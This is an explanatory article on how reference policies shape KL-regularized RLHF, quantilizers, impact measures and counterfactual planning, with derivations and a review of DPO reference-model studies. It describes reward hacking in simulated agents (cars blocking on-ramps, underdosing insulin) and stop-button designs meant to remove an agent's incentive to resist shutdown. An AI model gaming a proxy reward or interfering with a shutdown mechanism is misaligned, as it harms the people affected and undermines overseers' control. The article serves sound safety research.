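# How the choice of reference policy shapes regularized and counterfactual objectives

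## What a reference is and where it enters four objectives

In AI safety, a reference is whatever an objective compares an agent's behaviour with. It can be another agent's usual behaviour, a distribution of ordinary actions, a state of the world, or a model of the world. Designers add a reference because they can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, and a system that skilfully pursues an inexact goal may do harm. The reference lets them compare the system with something more familiar, such as how people usually act or what would have happened if the system had stayed off.

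Four objectives that use a reference policy took their present form between about 2016 and 2021. One, a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the same model, is now routine in training language models. The other three (quantilizers, impact measures and counterfactual planning) have mostly been studied in theory and in small simulated environments.

### Policies and proxy rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A driver who brakes at 95 of every 100 amber lights has a policy of 0.95 for braking and 0.05 for driving on. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text (RLHF Book, *Definitions*). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called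 the reward, and changes its policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

In practice, that number is a proxy reward, a score that only partly matches what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well among human drivers, but cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely and the average rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still. On the true reward, which is the negative of total commute time, the trained policy did about 25 times worse than a policy modelled on ordinary human driving.

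Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some range of behaviour and pick a score that works within it. They define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ without limit. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a score that tracks the true reward under human driving may fail for a policy that does stop there. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns. The base policy therefore determines both where the score can be trusted and the level of true reward below which training has made matters worse.

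One remedy is to let the agent optimize the score while keeping it near the behaviour for which the score made sense. In the traffic simulator, optimizing the same flawed score with a well-tuned penalty for departing from the human-like policy produced shorter commutes than the human-like policy did.

### The four objectives

The penalty on language models belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and the language model then trains to score well with it. For a prompt x and a reply y, the objective is:

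maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The objective is to maximize reward minus a penalty for answering differently from the reference policy π_ref. The penalty is KL, a measure of difference between two distributions that is worked through below, multiplied by a weight β. A larger β holds the model closer to π_ref. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy maximizing the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include this penalty, and π_ref is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, though sometimes it is an earlier checkpoint. The best policy under the objective is π_ref reweighted toward high-reward replies.

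A quantilizer has no charge to pay. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a milder alternative to maximizing. It starts from a base distribution γ over actions and ranks the actions by the utility they promise. Ties aside, it chooses action a with probability:

P(a) = γ(a) / q  if a lies in the top fraction q of γ, and 0 otherwise

The agent picks at random from the best fraction q of ordinary actions, so with q = 0.1 it draws from the top tenth. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, suggests weighting each action in γ by how likely a human is to take it, which makes the agent a compromise between a person and a maximizer. Because the choice is random, no one has to verify that any single action is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where the pick is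 very likely safe. Taylor proves that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of sampling from γ directly.

Impact measures shift attention from actions to their results. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form, here slightly shortened, as:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state of the world, R_spec is the reward the designers specified, b is a baseline state, d measures how far s lies from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent is rewarded for doing the task and penalized for leaving the world different from the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the trade-off with a vase and an omelette. An agent hurrying from one point to another would break a vase on the shortest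 path, because its specified reward doesn't include vases. With the penalty added, the small gain from the shortcut no longer outweighs the penalty for breaking the vase, but the larger reward for making an omelette still outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. Designers can choose b to be the starting state or the state that would follow if the agent took the no-op, the action of doing nothing, either from the start or from the latest step.

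Counterfactual planning goes a different way. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, separates the world in which an agent learns and acts from the planning world, a model in which it looks for its best action. Ordinarily the planning world is as accurate as the agent can make it. A counterfactual planner gets one that is wrong on purpose:

action in the real world = π_p(s),  where π_p maximizes expected reward in planning world p

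The agent finds the best action in an imagined world, then carries it out in the real one. In one of Holtman's designs, the stop button in the imagined world does not stop the agent, so the agent has no direct reason to keep people away from the real button.

| Objective | Kind of reference | Who supplies it | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized training | A policy, π_ref | Developers, usually by freezing a copy of the model before this stage of training | Earns more for staying near it |
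| Quantilizer | A distribution over actions, γ | Designers, for instance from a model of what people do | Samples from it |
| Impact measure | A state of the world, b | Designers choose the rule; a simulator or model computes the state | Earns more for staying near it |
| Counterfactual planner | A model of the world, p | The agent's learning system builds a model and the designers alter it | Plans inside it |

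Some of these objectives are more closely related than others. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, call quantilization closely related to KL regularization, and Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers and impact penalties as alternative ways to avoid reward hacking. Counterfactual planning is the least similar of the four. Holtman notes that other safety designs put a counterfactual term into the reward function. Counterfactual planning leaves the reward unchanged and changes the world in which the agent pursues it, and its objective has no term that measures closeness to a reference. It belongs with the others because, in all four, changing the reference while holding the reward fixed changes the agent's behaviour.

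### Density ratio, support and KL divergence

As a simple example, suppose a car on the on-ramp can only merge or stop. The reference policy, copied from human drivers, merges with probability 0.99 and stops with probability 0.01. The trained agent does each with probability 0.5.

The density ratio of an action is its probability under the agent divided by its probability under the reference. For stopping, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, so the agent stops fifty times as often as people do. For merging, it is 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.51.

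KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with the average taken under the distribution that stands first. With natural logarithms:

KL(agent ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.51) + 0.5 · ln(50) ≈ 1.61

KL(reference ‖ agent) = 0.99 · ln(1.98) + 0.01 · ln(0.02) ≈ 0.64

The two results differ, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though engineers often call it "KL distance". It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. RLHF puts the agent first. As Lambert explains, this order makes the penalty large when the agent puts substantial probability where the reference puts little, as in the blocked on-ramp example. The penalty also takes little compute. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, a training program can subtract the reference's log-probability from the agent's at each token of a reply and add up the differences.

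Support is the set of actions or outputs to which a distribution gives more than zero probability. If the human drivers never stopped, stopping lies outside the reference's support, and KL(agent ‖ reference) is infinite if the agent ever stops. The reverse divergence is only 0.69 for an agent that stops half the time. An agent under the first penalty can therefore never leave the support, and neither can a quantilizer, which samples only from the support of γ. There is good reason to want this restriction. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents against the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy under the reference policy. They point out that the correlation constrains nothing where the reference has zero probability, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

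The boundary of the reference's support hardly matters for language models. A standard model gives every token some probability, however small, so almost any text is inside the support, and the penalty depends on how improbable the text is under the reference.

### Choice, strength and measure

Which reference to use, how strongly it binds, and how to measure distance from it are three separate decisions. Lindner and colleagues treat them separately for impact measures, and the same separation helps with the other objectives. Krakovna and colleagues traced some faults of impact penalties to the baseline, including agents interfering with things that other people were about to do. Another fault came from the distance measure and can't be fixed by changing the baseline. If d records only how hard it is to get back to the baseline, breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred,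 since neither can be undone.

The parameters β, q and λ set how strongly the reference influences the agent. Lindner and colleagues pass on a suggestion that λ expresses how wrong the designers think their specified reward might be. This interpretation is helpful, but λ is still hard to choose because the useful range can be narrow. Designers who start with a high λ and lower it in steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. A counterfactual planner has no such weight, so its designers can only vary how much they alter the planning world.

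The measure of distance can matter as much as the reference. An alternative to KL is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the agent-to-reference density ratio, averaged under the agent, minus one. It grows much faster than KL as the agent's conduct becomes rarer under the reference. Suppose an agent always stops on the ramp. If the human drivers stop once in 100 times, KL is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If they stop once in 10,000 times, KL only doubles, to 9.2, while χ² rises to 9,999.

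The effect of a reference policy also depends on what the penalty compares. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that favoured saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Even at its best setting, a KL penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy. With the same reference, a KL penalty on the states and actions the policy reached improved the true reward by about a third.

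### Misspecified references

All of this assumes that the reference is a suitable one. *Embedded Agency* raises the doubt for quantilizers: "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" For KL-regularized training, Cohen and colleagues distinguish a trusted policy from a model that predicts it. A trusted policy is behaviour, such as that of a group of people, that designers believe avoids certain bad outcomes; it need not be trustworthy in every respect. The policy in the formula is often only the predictive model, and staying close to that model does not guarantee staying close to the trusted policy.

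A reference is misspecified when it lacks the property its designers chose it for. This fault is separate from a misspecified reward, and a system may have both. An imitation model can give non-negligible probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. A quantilizer's base distribution γ may give harmful actions much more probability than anyone supposed. Doing nothing (the no-op) is a sensible baseline for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues observe that it would likely cause a crash for a system driving a car on a highway.

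A counterfactual planner's planning world is false by design, so it is misspecified when it differs from the real world in a way the designers did not intend. Holtman describes such a failure, in which the agent's learning system makes a specific error about how the real world works, and an action that is best in the planning world damages a safety mechanism in the real one.

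## How the reference fixes the optimum of a KL-regularized objective

The KL-regularized objective has an exact solution in which the reference policy is a multiplier. For each prompt x, the best policy is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula raises or lowers each reply's reference probability according to its reward, and a smaller β makes these changes larger. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from this formula. The formula can also be read as a Bayesian update with π_ref as the prior.

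### Deriving the optimum

The proof is short, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets it out for whole replies. Leave out x, which stays fixed, and write the KL penalty as an average over the policy's own replies:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the reference term combine into one logarithm:

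J(π) = β · E_π[ log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) − log π(y) ]

By the definition of π*, the product inside the first logarithm is Z · π*(y). Z is the same for every policy, so it moves outside the average:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the second term depends on π, and it lowers the objective unless π equals π*, where it is zero. So π* is the only optimal policy, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity for any policy within the reference's support. It assumes that Z is finite, which can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead derives π* by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to one.

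Suppose a model is asked for a drink and can suggest coffee or tea. The reference suggests coffee with probability 0.9 and tea with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for coffee and 0.2 for tea, and β is 0.1. Tea's multiplier is exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which gives weights of 0.9 for coffee and 0.74 for tea, so the best policy suggests tea 45% of the time. It scores 0.049 on the objective, while the unchanged reference scores 0.020. Always suggesting tea scores −0.030, because the KL penalty of 0.230 is larger than the reward of 0.2.

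### Zeros, rare outputs and reward units

Because the reference is a multiplier, π* has the same support as the reference. An output with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability however high its reward, and if the reference gives every output some probability, so does π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the second property as a guarantee against mode collapse, in which a model settles on one or a few outputs. The guarantee is weak in practice. At β = 0.1, if a reply's reward is two units below the best one's, its probability relative to the best reply is divided by about 500 million, though it is still not zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same in a mathematical model of training on noisy correctness checks. Any positive β prevents total collapse onto wrong answers, but as β shrinks the balance point can come arbitrarily close to collapse.

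For outputs with positive probability, it helps to take logarithms:

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Making y ten times as likely under the reference would make it ten times as likely under π* if Z stayed fixed, but Z changes too because its sum includes y. The elasticity of π*(y), its percentage change when y's reference weight rises one percent relative to the other outputs, is 1 − π*(y). An output with an optimal probability of 0.001 becomes 9.9 times as likely when its reference weight rises tenfold, while tea, which already has 45%, only about doubles, to 89%. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the same factor for the response of π*(y) to y's own reward, where the relative rate of change per unit of reward is (1 − π*(y))/β. The formula for the reference elasticity does not contain β, so the reference's effect on a rare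 output is just as large under a weak penalty.

Replacing one reference by another has the same effect as editing the reward. For every policy π, provided the two references have the same support:

E_π[ r ] − β KL( π ‖ π_new ) = E_π[ r + β log( π_new / π_old ) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_old )

At β = 0.1, if an output is ten times as likely under the new reference as under the old one, the optimum changes as if the output's reward had risen by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. At β = 0.01, the equivalent increase is only about 0.023.

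The elasticity does not depend on β, so a tenfold increase in an output's reference probability always multiplies its weight by ten. The reward bonus needed for the same effect shrinks with β, because a smaller β makes each unit of reward count for more. The bonus is 0.23 at β = 0.1 and 0.023 at β = 0.01. Whether the reference changes which output is favored depends on how large a reward gap it has to overcome. At β = 0.1, one full unit of reward multiplies an output's weight by about 22,000, so a tenfold difference in the reference will rarely be enough to favor a clearly worse answer.

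*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the optimum keeps the reference's proportions within any group of outputs that earn the same reward. In mathematics training, for example, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. All correct solutions then earn the same reward, so the reference alone determines what share of them are readable. Small differences between references also compound over a long reply. If a new reference makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, it makes the whole reply 7.3 times as likely, which has the same effect on the optimum as adding 0.2 to the reply's reward at β = 0.1.

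The reference acts like part of the reward, so a suitable reward can cancel its effect. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a reward that is positive for outputs that are too rare under the reference and negative for those that are too common. With this reward, the optimum is exactly the desired distribution. Designers who could write such a reward would have little need for a reference. Even this reward could not give any probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference.

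Resetting the reference during training weakens the original reference's influence. If π* from one round becomes the reference for the next, the second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, giving π_ref · exp(2r/β) up to normalization. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows in general that such rounds are equivalent to one optimization against the first reference at a different scale. Ten full rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.01.

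### Several references at once

Designers can also penalize departure from several references, giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. With the policy first in each KL term, as in RLHF, this averages the logarithms of the reference probabilities, and averaging logarithms gives a geometric mixture:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_1(y)^α₁ · π_2(y)^α₂ · …

The optimum is then the usual formula with π_mix in place of π_ref. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves this exactly, whereas work from 2024 had only an approximation. If two equally weighted references give a reply probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, its weight in the mixture before normalization is their geometric mean, 0.01. If either reference gives the reply zero probability, its weight is also zero, so the optimum can only produce replies that have nonzero probability under every reference.

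Ordinary language models give every text some probability, so this veto is partial and its strength depends on the weights. Suppose a cautious model gives a dangerous reply a probability of 10⁻¹². At a weight of 0.5, the model contributes a factor of 10⁻⁶, but at a weight of 0.1 the factor is only about 0.06.

Putting the reference first, KL(π_ref ‖ π), gives what researchers call forward KL, while the usual RLHF order is reverse KL. The forward version has a different optimum:

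π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This solution has no exponential, so lower-reward outputs lose probability much more slowly than under reverse KL. For example, if two strategies have equal reference probability and rewards one unit apart, then at β = 0.1 the worse one keeps 4.8% of the probability under forward KL and about 0.005% under reverse KL. Forward KL still concentrates probability on the best strategy when the reward gap is large enough compared with β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves this with an upper bound on the probability left outside the best strategy.

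With several references, forward KL replaces π_ref with an arithmetic mixture, the weighted average of their probabilities. If two equally weighted references give a reply probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the mixture gives it 0.0505. If the second reference gave it zero, the mixture would still give it 0.05, so an output has nonzero probability in the mixture as long as at least one reference gives it nonzero probability.

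*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* describes the two results as covering the intersection and the union of the supports. The first description is exact. The second, for forward KL, needs a condition, which is met when the mixture of references gives every output some probability, as it does with language models. Forward KL allows any output that at least one reference allows, but it does not directly penalize outputs to which all the references give zero probability, so a high reward can lead the policy to produce them. Suppose the references always give a reply with reward 0, and a reply they never give has reward 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the second reply 90% of the time.

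The same paper bounds the loss from learning the reward from a limited number of human comparisons. With reverse KL, the bound for the regularized objective is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so doubling the data halves it. The bound for true reward alone is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times the data. With forward KL, both bounds shrink at this slower rate, though the one for true reward does so only if β decreases as the data grow. The proofs assume bounded rewards, a finite set of candidate reward models and a ceiling on the density ratio between the policy and the mixed reference. Because the results are upper bounds on the loss, they don't establish that forward KL requires more data.

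### Preference collapse

If the reference policy multiplies into the result, its biases carry over too. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, a reply's odds of winning depend on exp(r), where r is its reward. Xiao and colleagues want the trained language model to reproduce those odds, so that if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model chooses apples 70% of the time.

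At β = 1, the odds under π* are the human odds multiplied by the reference's odds. If the reference gives apples 80% and oranges 20%, the 70% preference for apples becomes 90%. If those probabilities are swapped, it falls to 37%, which reverses the majority preference. Only a reference that gives both equal probability preserves the 70%. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the bias.

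They use the term preference collapse for cases where the reference gives one of two replies nearly all of their combined probability, so the optimum does too and the minority preference all but disappears. To see whether this occurs, they sampled pairs of replies with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The references' relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers a reply's probability. If so, the result is weaker evidence about minority views, because a long reply can be improbable even when the opinion it expresses is common across other wordings.

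Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty by −log π(y), whose average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its replies are. They solve a differential equation to show that, apart from terms that leave the optimum unchanged, this is the only regularizer that makes the optimum proportional to exp(r). An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes clear what the change removes:

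−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = entropy of π + E_π[ log π_ref(y) ]

The new regularizer keeps the entropy and drops the reference term. Xiao and colleagues note that this is the same as a KL penalty at β = 1 with a uniform reference, which gives every possible string of tokens the same probability.

The uniform reference implied by an entropy term works badly for language. OPT-1.3B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, and almost every possible string is gibberish that the reward model was never trained to score. After training with the entropy term, its text had a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. (Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and fluent text has a low value.) The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the reference as a filter, applying only the entropy term where π_ref exceeds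 a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty below it. The reference still determines what counts as natural text, but it no longer weights the choices above the threshold.

With this version, the language model's pairwise preferences were closer to the reward model's, and the average divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Other changes make the gain hard to interpret. In the OPT runs, the replies were usually more than twice as long as under the KL penalty, and length strongly affects the probabilities being compared. The entropy of the replies also fell, although the method was meant to spread them out. At β = 1, the KL-trained OPT model's divergence from the reference rounded to zero, so its results reflect the starting model more than π*.

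The argument also depends on β. With a neutral reference at β = 0.1, a 70-to-30 human preference for apples over oranges becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1. A reference that favours oranges 80 to 20 reduces those odds only to about 1,200 to 1. The minority view nearly disappears in both cases, mostly because the small β sharpens the reward. Xiao and colleagues deal with other values of β by treating r/β as the reward to match, which accepts the sharpening as given.

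*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to reward maximization itself. According to the paper, maximizing expected reward pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and the KL penalty only counteracts this. The proposed remedy is to divide the reward by the outcome's probability, so that rarer outcomes count for more. Xiao and colleagues' own first result supports this explanation, since without any regularizer, the best policy gives the majority's answer every time even when preferences are split 51 to 49.

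The bias from the reference follows directly from the formula, but it is only one way to lose a minority view. The reward causes most of the loss when β is small, and the reference causes most of it when β is large. Whether the loss is a fault depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues ask for a model's proportions to match people's only where there is no single correct answer. In arithmetic, for example, a model should not give wrong sums as often as people do.

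### What finite training reaches

Training does not reach π* exactly. By the identity above, a policy π scores β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the best possible value. At β = 0.01, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the optimum loses only 0.1 units of reward. A small β makes the optimum extreme, but it also means that closing the remaining gap to the optimum raises the score very little.

A training program may also fail to follow its intended objective. It is infeasible to sum over every possible reply, so developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled ones. The simplest estimator, k1, is log(π/π_ref). Another, k3, is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which has the same average and often less noise. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested both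 placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Estimator and placement | Average update from the penalty | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable, with the better scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Resembles forward KL | Stable, with lower scores |

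With k1 in the loss, the reference has no effect. π_ref does not depend on the parameters being trained, so its term vanishes when the loss is differentiated, and the remaining gradient averages to zero. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way at β = 0.5 and got curves almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty. Code can therefore include a reference model and a sizeable β without constraining the policy.

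The last row matters most because GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, puts k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues show that k3 replaces the correct pull toward the reference, log(π/π_ref), with 1 − π_ref/π. When an output is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct pull is 6.9, but k3 gives just under 1. When the output is 1,000 times less likely under the policy, the correct pull is −6.9, but k3 gives −999. k3 therefore restrains the policy too weakly where the density ratio π/π_ref is high, which is where a reverse-KL penalty should be strongest.

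Shah and colleagues identify the k3 update as the gradient of a forward KL at each token. For a one-token reply, training would then move toward the forward-KL optimum, β · π_ref/(λ − r), instead of the exponential one. For longer replies, the update matches the forward-KL gradient only at each token, not over the whole reply.

The correct gradient also gave better scores. At β = 0.05 with Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a relative 6% or so on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training data. With Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These scores don't show which model came closer to π*, since measuring that distance requires Z. Liu and colleagues add a third option, half the squared log ratio in the loss, and prove that it has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward. In their runs, it kept the policy closer to the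 reference than k3 did.

These results assume that the model learns from replies it has just written. Large training systems often save time by using replies from a slightly older version of the model. In that case, according to Shah and colleagues, none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient for whole replies. Liu and colleagues recommend reweighting each sample by its probability under the new model relative to the old one, but programs that put the penalty in the loss commonly omit this step. When Shah and colleagues let the samples lag well behind the model, training was unstable without a penalty but remained stable at β = 0.005 with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though both penalties are biased in this setting.

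## What language-model training shows about the choice of reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of compared answers, so it needs no sampled estimate of the KL penalty. The reference policy enters the loss through the probability it gives to each answer in the data, which makes it fairly easy to swap one reference for another and measure the effect.

### How DPO uses the reference

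DPO takes the formula for the KL-regularized optimum and solves it for the reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, give the result:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the density ratio. The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that the better answer wins is then:

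P(better answer wins) = σ( β · (Δ_π − Δ_ref) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Δ_π is the policy's margin, the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one, and Δ_ref is the same margin under the reference. The loss is the negative logarithm of this predicted probability. It falls as Δ_π increases relative to Δ_ref, and each pair influences training in proportion to the predicted probability that the worse answer wins. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, that probability is initially 0.5 for every pair.

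Suppose the reference gives the worse of two answers about 20 times the probability of the better one, so Δ_ref is −3. After some training at β = 1, the policy still gives the worse answer 2.7 times the probability, so Δ_π is −1. Because the policy's margin is now 2 above the reference's, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, the predicted chance that the better answer is preferred is 88%, and the pair's weight in training has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Yet if these were the only two answers, the model would produce the worse one 73% of the time.

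If people really choose the better answer 88% of the time, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 is exactly this policy, because the human odds of 7.4 to 1 multiply the reference odds of 1 to 20. At β = 0.1, however, the same human preference raises the better answer's log-probability margin by 20 over the reference's, so the optimum keeps the reference's ranking only where the reference favours the worse answer by more than 20. Long answers can differ by that much, since small differences per token add up.

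DPO also restrains the policy less directly than RLHF does. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, its KL constraint holds at the optimum but not during the training that leads there. The loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so both can become less likely while the loss improves. If the better answer falls from 10% to 5% and the worse one from 10% to 0.1%, the margin grows greatly, but about 15% of the probability moves to answers outside the comparison.

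### A weaker pull and a stronger reference

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) is the most direct study of the reference in DPO, but it is now two years old and used models that were small even then. Liu, Liu and Cohan started with two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Mistral family and one called Tulu 2, that had already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning. They trained both on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the model's win rate, corrected for length.

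The researchers used a copy of each model from the start of training as its reference and varied β. They also recorded how often the policy assigned a higher probability to the better answer in a validation pair.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
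| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Both references ranked under 44% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. At β = 0.1, the value that earlier projects with these models had used, neither policy reached 50% after DPO, although the implicit reward ranked 72% of the pairs correctly for Mistral and 77% for Tulu 2. With smaller values of β, the policies reversed more of the reference's rankings, as the formula predicts.

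Better rankings did not always produce better answers, though. At β = 0.005, Mistral ranked most pairs correctly, but its score was almost four points below its best, and Tulu 2 broke down. A deployed model writes its own answers rather than choosing between the two in a validation pair, so ranking accuracy is at best an indirect measure of quality, and answer length may also distort it.

Liu and colleagues examined individual tokens to look for the cause of the instability. When β was small, the trained model assigned a few tokens very different probabilities than the reference model did. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, and answers grew longer. A penalty on whole answers allows this because it doesn't limit how much any single token's probability can change.

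They then replaced the starting copy with a stronger reference, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the best score over all values of β.

| Model in training | Its own starting copy as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The two stronger references scored 20.55 and 34.40 on the same test, and the higher-scoring one was not the more useful for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained. The two Mistral models come from the same base model, while Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2. Compatibility does not seem to require a shared token vocabulary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text differently.

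Four pairings are weak evidence for a general rule. Tulu 2's gain from Llama 3 is 0.7 points, and with 804 instructions the sampling error alone is roughly one point. The Mistral result is more solid, but it looks more like imitation than improvement, because the best β was 1.0, a hundred times larger than with a copy of the starting model as reference, and the trained model scored almost exactly the same as its reference. Training has to be able to move away from the reference when that is the model one hopes to improve, but when the reference is already better, most of the benefit comes from staying close to it.

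The starting model does not appear in the formula for the optimum, so compatibility must matter through the path that training takes. With an unrelated reference, Δ_π and Δ_ref differ from the first step. Some pairs then begin with almost no influence because the policy's margin already far exceeds the reference's, and others begin with nearly full influence. This could explain why Tulu 2 degenerated under the Mistral reference at every β of 0.1 or below, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

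### Ignoring the reference where it is wrong

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, propose keeping the reference only for pairs it ranks correctly. They call a pair pessimistic if the reference gives the worse answer the higher probability. On these pairs, the training signal fades once the policy's margin passes the reference's, even if the policy still favours the worse answer. They call this premature satisfaction. The 20-to-1 example above uses their numbers.

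A better reference reduces the problem without removing it. With Llama-3-8B models as references, about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs stayed pessimistic even when the reference had already been through preference training of its own. The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO, changes one term in the loss:

Δ_π − Δ_ref becomes Δ_π − max(0, Δ_ref)

In the example, treating the reference's margin of −3 as zero raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.73. The weight stays above 0.5 until the policy favours the better answer. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly are trained with ordinary DPO.

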